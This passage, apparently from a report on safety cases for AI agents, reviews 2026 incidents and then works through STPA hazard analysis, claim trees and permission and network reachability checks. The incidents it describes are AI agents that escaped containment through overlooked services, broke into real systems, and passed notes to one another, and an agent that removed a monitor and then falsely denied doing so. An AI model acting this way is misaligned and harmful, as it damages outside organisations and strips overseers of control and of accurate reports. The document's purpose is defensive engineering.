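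Telling the model that it was offline was not a control either, and may have made matters worse. Anthropic reports that the models mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise, and says they might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the internet access. In the four runs that affected one organisation, the model continued after recognising that the system was real, but in another incident a newer model stopped. How much of the blame belongs to the models is disputed.

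The worst consequence was in those four runs, in which the model extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the organisation's production data. In the second incident, the model published harmful software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of the company's infrastructure. In the third, the model broke into a company's online application after scanning roughly 9,000 targets.

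The earliest incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone knew. None of the victims had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its findings on 30 July had not detected the activity. Once Anthropic looked, it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The logs were evidently good enough, and a claim that "we record everything the model does" would have been true throughout. But no person or automated process was reading the logs as the tests ran.

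The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor estimate of how often such an environment leads to harm. The total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many of those used Irregular's environment. The rate also depends on how often the model happened to look outside the environment. The misconfiguration may have been present in every run on those machines, including those in which nothing went wrong.

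### A name service, and an alarm that did not stop the run

By September, OpenAI had tightened its network restrictions and was giving models in training an offline copy of the web instead of live access. On 20 September it was training an agent to answer questions by searching. Its task was to identify the person behind a blog post from a set of clues, but the search tool kept returning unrelated results.

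OpenAI's safety case for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that got through, according to a company statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The first assumption was false. A misconfiguration let the environment's name service, which translates web addresses into the numeric addresses that machines use, reach the public internet. The agent discovered this and used the service to send questions to a public chatbot. As in July, the direct route was closed (a web proxy had refused the agent's request), but a supporting service that nobody thought of as an internet connection provided another route.

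The second assumption was true. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that a person began to review it soon afterwards. But the run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped at all. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

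The assumption that the run would stop also failed, though OpenAI does not mention it in the passage that Business Standard quotes. Detecting a problem limits harm only if it leads to action, so a safety case that relies on monitoring also needs a claim about how quickly the company can end a run, supported by a test of the stop mechanism. After July, OpenAI had told responders to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity was false, but it is unclear whether this alert qualified.

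After a first successful test, the agent sent 18 questions to the chatbot. OpenAI called the event "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but still considered it an important signal because it was the first such incident since the company had strengthened its security. The event exposed a gap in OpenAI's network controls, so the company paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned training of that model and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. OpenAI's own testing agents then found weaknesses in almost every service the company had left connected, according to Business Standard. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the agents' findings to strengthen its defences before frontier training resumed on 1 October.

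A smaller case from October concerned the monitors themselves. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI said that agents in two internal coding jobs had "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken" safeguards. OpenAI also said that on 6 October one of these agents removed a monitor and wrongly denied it. A company researcher quoted in Arab 48's *وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يحذف نظام مراقبة ثم ينكر ذلك* (2026) said the monitor was in the code the agent was editing and was not the one watching the agent.

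### What carries over to public deployments

The three main incidents took place in test or training environments, and the October cases took place in OpenAI's internal work. None happened in a product that the public was using.

The July and April incidents may have been more severe than similar failures would be in other deployments. Both companies had asked their models to attack computer systems and had left out safeguards that protect their public products. Some of OpenAI's tests may also have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models were less than 1% as likely to compromise systems outside their task when it gave them the instructions and agent program from its public coding product. The company measured this itself, on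 a test it devised after the incident, and the result doesn't show what the network allows.

Some of the incidents, however, happened outside hacking tests. The agent that left the first note in May was trying to get a missing data file. Another, on 8 May, tried to get online through the package service because it could not open the links in a spreadsheet task. The agent in September was doing a search task. Nobody had told these agents to attack anything, and an agent that a customer asks to finish a job with a broken link is in much the same position.

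The infrastructure faults carry over more readily, because they don't depend on the task. The coding agent in the example also has a package mirror, along with a ticket system and a log store, and its company should find out what each can connect to. Most public agents are allowed some internet access, so the claim "no route to the internet" would rarely apply to them. A company would instead claim that the agent can reach only certain places, and an overlooked service would undermine that claim in the same way. Anthropic's mistake is likely to recur wherever a company runs agents on machines that a supplier or customer configures.

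Detection may be worse outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct events because they had kept detailed records of their own agents, yet they still missed a good deal. In late August, outside researchers found activity by OpenAI agents on a German-language wiki. The activity dated from May, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, The Indian Express reports. This section covers only incidents that somebody found and a company explained in detail, so it can't show how common each kind of fault is.

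| Incident | Assumption that failed | Component at fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | An agent with no direct internet connection cannot reach the internet | Package service with its own connection |
| OpenAI, April to July | Agents on separate tasks cannot communicate | Shared login and storage in the package service |
| OpenAI, May to July | Warning signs reach someone who will stop the work | Alerts and the procedure for escalating them |
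| OpenAI, 19 July | Taking over one service does not expose the credentials of others | Machine accounts and the store of secrets |
| Anthropic, April to July | The partner's test environment is offline | Network configuration of the partner's machines |
| OpenAI, 20 September | The offline copy of the web is all the agent can reach | Name service setting |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A run stops once monitoring has flagged it | Automatic stop mechanism |
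| OpenAI, October | A coding agent will leave monitoring in place in the code it edits | Monitoring code that the agent had permission to change |

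## How is the argument built from hazards down to individual components?

The components that failed in 2026 mostly looked harmless: a service that fetched packages, a service that translated addresses, a shared login. To catch such faults beforehand, engineers can state the losses they want to prevent, draw the system and its boundary, find the hazards, and derive a requirement for each component, down to the individual permission, route, log record or setting that could allow a loss. They then attach evidence that each component meets its requirement, list their assumptions, and search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. They rarely finish in one pass, because a good defeater often exposes a component missing from the drawing.

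System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for the work up to and including the requirements. Nancy Leveson, whose gas tank example appeared earlier, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists several techniques behind classical safety cases, including two that concentrate on broken parts. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what happens if it fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and trace back the combinations of failures that could cause it. STPA instead treats an accident as a failure of control, in which somebody or something gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or doesn't give one that is needed. Every part may be working as designed when this happens, as with the build job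 that let the coding agent alter a shared library.

### Losses, hazards and the boundary

The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. The company with the coding agent might name three:

- L1: The company charges customers the wrong amount.
- L2: Customer data reaches someone outside the company.
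- L3: Another of the company's products breaks.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. It has to be something the company can control, so a burglar is not a hazard in this sense, but an unlocked door is. For the coding agent, three hazards cover a lot of ground:

- H1: Code that nobody has tested and approved runs in a live product (leads to L1 or L3).
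- H2: Customer data is on a machine that can send it out of the company (leads to L2).
- H3: The agent carries on after it has started acting outside its ticket (can lead to any of the three).

Engineers restate each hazard as a system-wide rule that forbids it, such as "no code runs in a live product until someone has tested and approved it". They later split each rule into requirements for individual components.

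They also have to decide where the system ends. A tighter boundary reduces the evidence they need, because nothing outside it has to be supported. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether a safety case holds together only because its boundary was narrowed. The package mirror belongs inside the boundary because, if the company left it out, it could easily show that customer data stays on its machines, but the result would be worth very little.

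### Who controls what

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The platform team is at the top of the company's diagram and sets permissions, network rules and configuration. The engineer assigns tickets, approves changes and can stop a run. The model proposes actions, the agent program carries them out, and the repository service accepts or refuses changes. Test results, proposed changes, log entries and alerts travel back up.

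Every controller acts on a picture of the current state, which Leveson calls its process model, and many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes that the service always waits for test results will approve changes more freely. Engineers can check what a person believes or what a conventional program does with its inputs, but they can't directly inspect a language model's picture of its situation or the rule it uses to choose an action. The cautious approach is to assume that the model may take any action its account allows and look for requirements that would still hold.

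STPA doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the model is to do so, which makes it usable for a learned component. But to decide which hazard deserves the most money, the company still needs estimates of how often things go wrong and how bad the result would be.

### Four unsafe actions

In the third step, the engineers go through every command in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. A controller might give a command that creates a hazard, fail to give one that is needed, give one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. In the fourth step, they write causal scenarios, which describe how each unsafe action could happen. In the table, a branch is a named line of work within a repository.

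| Unsafe action | Hazard | Causal scenario | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent merges its own change to the billing code | H1 | An engineer gave the agent's account a wider role so that it could delete old branches, and the role includes the right to merge | Permission |
| The agent runs tests on data copied from real customers | H2 | The tests send crash reports to an outside vendor, and the sandbox shares its network rules with the engineers' laptops, which are allowed to reach that vendor | Network path |
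| The engineer does not stop a run that keeps trying to change the payroll code | H3 | The repository service refuses every attempt but records only the changes it accepts, so the engineer sees nothing unusual | Missing log record |
| The repository service merges an approved change before the tests finish | H1 | The rule that makes the service wait applies to a branch by name, and the team has since renamed the branch | Wrong setting |

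None of these scenarios requires the model to have harmful goals. The renamed branch is the easiest to miss because the settings page still lists the rule, so a reviewer who reads it will conclude that the rule is working. In the payroll scenario, the permission works as intended, and the harm comes later, when the agent finds something that its account does allow.

Each scenario produces a requirement: the agent's account must not be able to merge, the sandbox must have its own network rules, the repository service must record refusals, and the merge rule must apply to whichever branch the company builds the live product from.

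A requirement can be worded so that it covers one cause of a hazard and misses another. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described new network controls in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). They were designed so that a single compromise of a workload or supporting service would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet. In September, an agent reached the internet through a misconfigured name service that nobody had compromised. OpenAI was still putting the controls in place in August, so the September environment may not have had all of them, but even a system that fully met the requirement could have had this fault. A safer requirement is that no single fault, whether an attack, a bug or a wrong setting, opens a route to the internet.

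STPA might also have missed the name service. A control structure shows commands and feedback, and a service that translates addresses gives no commands that engineers would think to draw. They also need an inventory of what is connected to what, made from the running network rather than from memory.

### The claim tree

To turn the analysis into a safety case, the company claims that the hazards don't occur and uses the requirements as lower-level claims. The claim from the first section, that the agent can change only the billing repository, becomes one branch, amended to deal with the build job:

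- Top claim: While it works on billing tickets, the agent can cause L1, L2 or L3 only through a change that an engineer has approved and that has passed the tests.
  - Argument: Approved changes aside, L1 and L3 need H1, and L2 needs H2. Claims 1 and 2 rule out H1, and claim 3 rules out H2. Claim 4 deals with H3 and limits the damage if another claim turns out to be false.
  - Claim 1: Directly or through any job it sets off, the agent can change code in the billing repository and in no other.
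    - Claims 1.1 and 1.2: The agent's account can write only to that repository, and the agent cannot obtain other credentials. Evidence: the permission list and the search for stored passwords and keys.
    - Claim 1.3: No job that the agent's changes set off can write to another product's code. Evidence: the rights of every account under which such a job runs.
  - Claim 2: No change by the agent reaches the live billing software until an engineer has approved it and it has passed the tests.
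    - Claim 2.1: The agent's account cannot approve or merge a change. Evidence: all the rights in its role, and a refusal when a tester tries to merge from the account.
    - Claim 2.2: The repository service merges only after the tests have passed. Evidence: a record of which branch the company builds the live software from, the rule for that branch, and a refusal when a tester submits a change that fails.
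  - Claim 3: Customer data cannot leave the company from the sandbox.
    - Claim 3.1: The sandbox can connect only to the repository service, the package mirror, the ticket system and the log store. Evidence: the network rules, and the results of trying to connect elsewhere.
    - Claim 3.2: None of these four services passes the agent's data to the outside. Evidence: a list of each service's outgoing connections and what it sends over them.
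  - Claim 4: If the agent starts acting outside its ticket, an engineer stops it within 15 minutes.
    - Claim 4.1: The log store receives a record of every refused request. Evidence: a comparison of requests that testers made in order to be refused with the records that arrived.
    - Claim 4.2: Three refusals on one ticket alert an engineer on call, who can end the run. Evidence: timed drills, some of them at night.

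Most of the lowest-level claims in the argument need both a list and an attempt as evidence. A list covers every case but helps only if the service enforces it, while an attempt shows that the service enforced the rule for one request. Together they are much stronger evidence than either alone.

The top claim deliberately does not cover how often engineers approve bad changes, which depends on the model and on the people reviewing its work. A complete safety case would need another branch for this, with evidence such as how many planted mistakes reviewers catch.

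### Assumptions and defeaters

The company can now write down the tree's assumptions, which are that the repository service enforces its own settings, the cloud provider isolates its customers from one another, and nobody has stolen an engineer's password. The company also notes the event that would make each assumption false, such as the vendor announcing a serious flaw.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish ordinary assumptions, which may turn out to be true, from "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that everyone knows are inaccurate but that are "true enough" for the decision. The control structure contains one, since it shows a single agent although the company may run forty copies at once. This doesn't weaken claim 2.1, because no copy's account can merge. It is dangerous for any claim that depends on what one agent can find out by itself, because copies can share information, as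 OpenAI learned when its agents began leaving each other notes.

To search for defeaters, the same paper proposes borrowing from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply a fixed list of guidewords, such as "no", "late" or "other than", to each part of a design. Here they would apply them to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence. "Approved, but by someone other than the right person" is a quick way into claim 2. A sweep of the tree above should turn up at least these doubts:

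- The tests are in the billing repository, which the agent is allowed to edit. An agent that can't get a change to pass may alter the test, and then claim 2.2 is true but worthless. The company could keep a set of tests that the agent cannot write to.
- The agent can write comments on tickets. If it suggests a command and a colleague in operations runs it on the live database, customers may get wrong bills although no code has changed. The argument under the top claim is then false, because L1 doesn't need H1.
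- An agent that acts outside its ticket but within its permissions produces no refusals. It could rewrite an unrelated part of the billing code without alerting anyone. Claim 4 is too broad, and the company should narrow it to repeated attempts at forbidden actions or find another signal.
- The repository service enforces claims 1 and 2 and also supplies the records for claim 4. A single fault in it could remove the barrier and the alarm together, which is a common-cause failure. A second record, kept by the agent program, would help.

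The defeater about ticket comments is the most troubling because it concerns a hazard that nobody had listed. STPA makes such omissions less likely by requiring engineers to examine every command in their control diagram, but it doesn't cover commands missing from the diagram, and no step proves that the list of hazards is complete.

The person who signs the safety case won't be able to follow all of this in detail. Barrett and colleagues want that person to keep a register of what they do not understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a manager doesn't need to know how the log store copies its records if drills show that the copies arrive. But it matters a great deal what else the package mirror connects to, and a manager who doesn't know should either find out or decline to sign.

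### What published templates offer

Few companies would want to build all this from nothing, and researchers have published templates. The tree above fits most naturally into the BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues proposed in 2025. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that a safety case should treat safety alongside ethical concerns such as privacy, join the technical and social parts of the argument, and follow established safety practice. The argument covers the surrounding system as well as the model, so it has a place for permissions and network rules from the start. A company that uses this structure still has to do the detailed analysis, because including the surrounding system in the argument doesn't by itself help anyone notice a detail such as a renamed branch.

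Lee and colleagues offer a vocabulary and reusable parts for building safety cases. They sort claims into three types (assertions, constraints and capabilities), arguments into five types, and evidence into seven families, which range from experiments to formal proofs. A real safety case may mix these freely. They also provide four patterns for problems that make AI hard to assure: capabilities that developers discover only after training, the lack of a correct answer to test against, continual updates, and decisions that depend on whether a threshold is crossed.

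These are mostly problems with models. According to Lee and colleagues, classical safety cases depend on precise specifications, known failure modes and components that respond to the same input in the same way. A repository service comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a language model does. The older deductive style of argument therefore suits claims 1 to 3 for the coding agent, and the new patterns are more useful for the missing branch about bad changes.

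Their point about updates is an exception, because it affects the whole tree. A company that buys its model from a vendor may get a new version without notice, so it can't freeze the system it assessed. Claims 1 to 3 would still hold, since they are not about the model. Reviewers who had learned to spot the old model's mistakes might miss the new one's.

Barrett and colleagues applied their approach to RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a general-purpose coding agent to write product code. The analysis covers one route to harm, scheming by the agent, partly because Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro could serve as a ready-made component about the model.

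RobotCorp has to assure the parts it runs itself. The team withdrew the case's inherited grounds for trusting oversight and developed a separate argument for overseeing the agent's code. It also challenged a claim about take-down on timing: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the model's abilities while the claim is in force, and code already in robots that customers have bought. The last seriously limits any claim like claim 4, because stopping the agent does not remove code that has already shipped.

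RobotCorp must take the model largely on trust. Barrett and colleagues point out that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they buy, but developers don't currently provide them. The person deciding for RobotCorp can rely on someone else's understanding, but has to mark and justify where that happens, a practice called "warranted deference". This is better than omitting the vendor's part. However, the researchers played the roles themselves in the trial, and they did not try out the tests they had designed to check a decision-maker's understanding.

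An attack on the assurance infrastructure itself can also lead to harm. In the coding-agent example, the exported permission lists, test results and log records all come from systems that the agent uses. Evidence is stronger if the agent could not have altered it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, eight days after the agent in training reached a public chatbot. They describe what the company thinks a safety case for frontier training should include, under three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents.

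The technical part has three pillars. The first is alignment training, which concerns the learned component and is meant to keep the model from learning bad behaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants agents and people to clean up training tasks that reward cheating. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and stop automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its thinking.

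Containment is the pillar that corresponds most closely to the tree above. After a safety analysis, developers would use saved copies of the model in training to attack their own sandboxes, the research infrastructure that hosts them, and every service the model could access, including the offline copy of the web. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof transcripts of what agents did.

The third pillar is monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert but nobody ended the run until much later. Under STPA, this would count as a command that came too late. The 30-minute rule OpenAI gave its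 responders in August handles this better because they must resolve the alert, not just acknowledge it.

The operational part helps enforce the safety case. Bu reports that another team member must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and that the training team must respond. A research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem such as a security flaw might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect immediately. In July OpenAI restarted its tests without establishing that other routes were closed, and a rule like this would have made that harder.

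The three vetoes are less independent than they look, because one of them may belong to someone whose own team wants the run to go ahead. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that the research leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. That does give them a reason to take the case seriously.

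Judged against the four parts that Buhl and colleagues expect of a safety case, the guidelines are strongest on evidence and on the process of challenge. Their scope is clear but narrow, because they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the coding agent at work. A training team would still have to state which losses it must prevent and how unlikely they must be, which is the objective, and argue that the three pillars together are enough.

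That argument is the hard part. A breach of containment can also put monitoring at risk, as the sensor credentials exposed in July showed, so the three pillars can't be treated as independent protections. A team that followed every guideline and simply listed the results would go straight from evidence to a claim of safety, the mistake Feakins and colleagues criticise.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, takes a harsher view in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). He thinks carrying out the whole list would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because the dangerous one may be left out. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto.

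His objection is a fair criticism of a list, but it applies to any safety case that starts from hazards, including the one for the coding agent, which omitted the ticket comments until someone thought of them. In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said that it evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. If its safety cases explain that judgement and name the losses and the shared components, they will contain the argument that the September guidelines leave each training team to write.

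## What can the system reach, and how can that be shown?

The coding agent's safety case omitted the ticket comments because it was built from a list of hazards. A company can catch some omissions by instead listing everything the agent can do, directly or through other services, and checking whether the safety case allows each action. If R is the set of actions the agent can take and A is the set the safety case allows, the claim is R ⊆ A, and a single action in R but outside A makes it false. Including an impossible action in R wastes some effort, but leaving out a possible one may lead the company to sign a false claim.

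The list has to combine permissions with network paths, because an agent can usually act on a service only if it can connect to the service and the service accepts its request. In many companies one team manages accounts and another manages the network, and each may assume that the other's controls will hold. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a manager at the security vendor Forescout treats the two as one old problem, in which an overlooked connection defeats a firewall rule much as an excessive permission defeats a ban on seeing certain data. The July break-in involved both. In OpenAI's first account, the models gained more privileges and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access.

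Getting R right doesn't help if A is too broad. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its agents' hacking ability, it gave them internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets outside their task, without needing to get around a network control. AISI tightened its internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered the tests' design before resuming most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

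### Counting excess privilege

An identity is an account that a service can recognise, and it may belong to a person, a program or a machine. A permission pairs an action with a resource, such as "merge changes" with "the billing repository". Administrators usually group permissions into roles, such as "engineer", and assign the roles to identities.

Least privilege becomes measurable once the company writes permissions down as sets. If G is the set it has granted and N is the set the task needs, the excess privilege is G \ N, which means everything in G that is not in N. Suppose the company had started by giving the coding agent the same role as its engineers. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

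| Service | What the agent needs | What the engineers' role grants | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository service (40 repositories) | 3: read, edit a branch and propose a merge in billing | 76: read all 40; edit branches, propose merges and merge in 12 | 73 |
| Ticket system (6 projects) | 2: read and comment on billing tickets | 12: read and comment in every project | 10 |
| Package mirror | 1: download | 2: download and upload | 1 |
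| Log store | 1: add records | 3: add, read and delete records | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 86 |

The total is only a rough guide, because it gives every permission the same weight. Read access to 39 unrelated repositories accounts for nearly half of the excess. It doesn't by itself break any claim in the safety case, but it makes claim 1.2 harder to support. The agent could now find a stored password in 44 places, up from five. A few other permissions do immediate damage. The right to merge billing changes makes claim 2.1 false, the right to delete log records lets the agent remove evidence of its own refusals, and the right to upload to the mirror lets it alter software that every team downloads.

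The company therefore writes a separate role for the agent. The role has 17 permissions, ten more than the agent needs, because the ticket system can only give an account access to all six projects or none. The extra permissions let the agent comment on the operations team's tickets, and such a comment could lead a colleague to run a harmful command. Even a small excess can therefore matter a great deal, and removing it may require a different ticket system.

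Deciding which permissions the agent needs is harder than counting the ones it has. The company could look at which permissions the agent used over a month, but that would miss those needed for a yearly task and might include some the agent should never have used. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. Someone who used the records of that test to work out which permissions the assistant needed might have included the right to grant access.

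The article's remedy is to replace the standing role with authority for one action. Once the employee confirms, the system records the agent, the employee's account, the dashboard and the one action the agent may take. That authority works once and expires if unused. The company could similarly give the coding agent the right to edit one branch while it works on one ticket. N would then be small, and an engineer would have stated it in advance.

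### Where the limits apply

Agents often act on behalf of a person, and should then have no more access than that person has. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance to this effect from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. If an employee cannot open a record in the normal application, an agent working for that employee should not be able to fetch it either. Rittenhouse and Johnson want the company's existing access system to apply this limit when the data is retrieved, before it reaches the model.

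An employee's permissions usually go far beyond what any one task needs. *Secure AI Agents*, from the cloud data company Snowflake, describes a ceiling on what an agent can do when acting for a user. The agent gets only the permissions that both the user and the ceiling allow. In Snowflake's example, agents may read every table but write only to a test database, and they cannot use administrators' roles. The ceiling depends on Snowflake recognising that a session belongs to an agent, and some outside agents have to identify themselves. A safety case that relied on the ceiling would therefore need evidence that no agent can connect as an ordinary user. With the settings in Snowflake's example, it would also have to justify letting agents read every table.

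Something other than the agent has to enforce the limits the company chooses. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend a policy engine, a separate program that checks each tool call against written rules, and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as examples. They consider it most important that the engine refuse anything the rules don't expressly allow.

Many agents don't have this separation. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the program that runs an agent to the kernel of an operating system. Ordinary programs ask the kernel for access to files, and the kernel can refuse because it runs with privileges that they lack. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents that people install on their own computers and extend with add-ons. In all four, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed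 input, so anyone who subverted that code could also reach the controls. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. The study left out coding agents, which Pirch and colleagues consider more tightly controlled, so the company's agent may not have this fault. The company should still ask which account the agent program runs under and whether that account can change the rules.

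The lifetime of a credential matters as well as its scope. A copied one-hour token is usable for at most an hour, compared with up to a year for a one-year key. Short-lived credentials would have limited how long later agents could use the key material that OpenAI's agents left for them. They help much less against the agent that currently holds them, since it can do a great deal in an hour, and hardly at all if it can request a new token whenever the old one expires. Teleport, which sells access-control software, recommends in its *Secure Agent Environment* documentation limiting the life of the virtual machine too, so that nothing the agent leaves there outlasts the task.

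### What the agent can do through other accounts

Teleport's documentation points out that an agent on someone's workstation can read any credentials available there and then do whatever that person can do. The agent's own permission list would not include this access, so the company has to follow such credentials from account to account to find the agent's effective permissions.

To work out what the agent can reach, the company starts a list with the agent's account. It adds every account whose credentials the agent can read and every account that runs instructions the agent can write. It repeats this for each new account until the list stops growing, then combines the permissions of all the accounts on the list.

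For the coding agent with its new role, the computation might go like this, again with invented numbers. The agent has 17 permissions. When it proposes a change, the repository service runs the tests under a separate test account, and those tests include code that the agent wrote. The test account has eight permissions, three of which the agent already has, so the total rises to 22. One of the five new permissions is the right to read a deployment key. The account behind that key has six permissions, one of which is already counted, so the total rises to 27. The effective excess is 27 − 7 = 20, and only 10 of those 20 permissions appear on the agent's own permission list.

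One of the last five permissions is the right to replace the live billing software, so the agent could change what customers pay without merging anything. Claim 2 is false, even though claim 2.1 and all its evidence are still correct. The easiest fix is to remove the deployment key from the test account, which brings the total down to 21.

### "No direct internet access" and "no path to the internet"

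Engineers can treat the network in the same way. They draw a directed graph, in which each machine or service is a point and an arrow from u to v means that u may connect to v. To find everything that the sandbox can reach, they start with R₀ = {sandbox} and repeatedly add whatever the current set can connect to:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : u → v for some u in Rₖ}

They stop when a step adds nothing. In the coding-agent example, R₁ adds the repository service, the package mirror, the ticket system and the log store. If the mirror downloads packages from the internet and the ticket system sends notifications through a mail server, R₂ adds the internet and the mail server.

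"No direct internet access" means there is no arrow from the sandbox to the internet. That is true here, and a test connection from the sandbox would fail. "No path to the internet" means the internet is in none of the sets. That is false here, because the sets include the internet from the second step on. Closing the mirror's connection wouldn't make it true, because R₃ would still contain the internet through the mail server.

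Each extra service adds more possible paths than people tend to expect. If the sandbox and the four services can all connect to one another and only the mirror has an internet connection, there are 16 routes from the sandbox to the mirror that visit no service twice. With a fifth service there are 65. Blocking the direct link from the sandbox to the mirror removes only one route.

A path in the graph doesn't mean that an agent can use it. The mirror may do nothing but fetch packages, exactly as its designers intended. The company can allow for this by counting how many services would have to misbehave for each path to work, and then taking the smallest number:

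- For the path through the mirror, the number is one.
- If the company puts a separately run filter between the mirror and the internet, that path needs two faults. If one administrator's login controls both the mirror and the filter, it effectively needs only one.
- For the ticket system, the number may be zero. If an outside contractor has subscribed to a ticket and the system emails every comment to subscribers, the agent can send data out of the company by writing a comment.

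The goal that OpenAI announced in August for its network controls amounts to a minimum of two compromises.

Data can move against the direction of a connection. For example, a firewall may let the log store connect to the sandbox but not the reverse. If the log store uses this connection to collect records, the agent can still pass it customer data in a record. For claims about data leaving the company, engineers should therefore draw an arrow wherever data can flow, whichever side opens the connection.

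Combining the two analyses can change the assessment. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. On paper, the coding agent has only the second, since its tickets may quote customer emails. If the test account can read customer data and the mirror can be made to carry messages, the agent has all three.

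### Analysing the settings with software

Real companies have thousands of accounts and rules, so nobody can do these computations by hand. Two kinds of tool help with different parts of the work.

AWS uses a tool called Zelkova to analyse permission policies, the written rules that determine what each account may do in its cloud. For example, Zelkova can warn customers that their stored files are open to the public. It translates a policy into a logical formula. In simplified form, a policy P allows a request r if at least one "allow" rule matches r and no "deny" rule does. The user also specifies what should be allowed, either as a second policy or as a standard condition such as "not open to the public". Zelkova then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to check whether P allows any request that this specification forbids.

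Suppose the coding agent's policy lets it read any storage folder whose name begins with "billing-test", but the company intends it to read only the folder called "billing-test", which holds invented data. If no other folder name matches yet, anyone who looks through the existing folders will find nothing wrong. The solver will still produce a counterexample such as "billing-test-2", which is useful because a colleague might later copy real customer data into a folder with that name. If the company corrects the policy and the solver finds that no counterexample is possible, the result covers every request anyone could make, which no amount of testing could do.

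The proof covers the written policy and assumes that the cloud service enforces it as written and that the translation is accurate. It also assumes that the input includes every policy that applies, such as those on groups and on stored files. A proof about the agent's account doesn't cover the test account, so the company has to run the check for every account that the agent can act through. The solver can run out of time without an answer, and a safety case should treat that as no evidence.

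Batfish, an open-source tool, does a similar job for networks. It takes the configuration of routers and firewalls, and can also take a cloud account's network settings. From these it works out how each device would direct traffic, and then whether any packet (a unit of network data) could get from one place to another. If one could, Batfish gives an example packet and its route. Engineers can use it to check a planned change before making it.

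Batfish doesn't cover bugs in a router's software or devices whose settings nobody supplied. For AI agents, the more serious gap is services that an agent can take over or use as a relay. An accurate analysis of OpenAI's July environment could have found that no packet from a sandbox could reach the internet. The agents still got out by exploiting a flaw in the package service, which let them reach a machine with internet access.

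So the company needs to build the combined graph itself. Batfish can supply the network connections, and a policy analyser can supply the permissions. People then have to add the relays, stored credentials and automatic jobs, and compute reachability over the whole graph.

| Method | Input | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission policy analysis, such as Zelkova | Written policies and a statement of what should be allowed | The policies allow no request outside that statement | The service enforces the policies as written, and none are missing |
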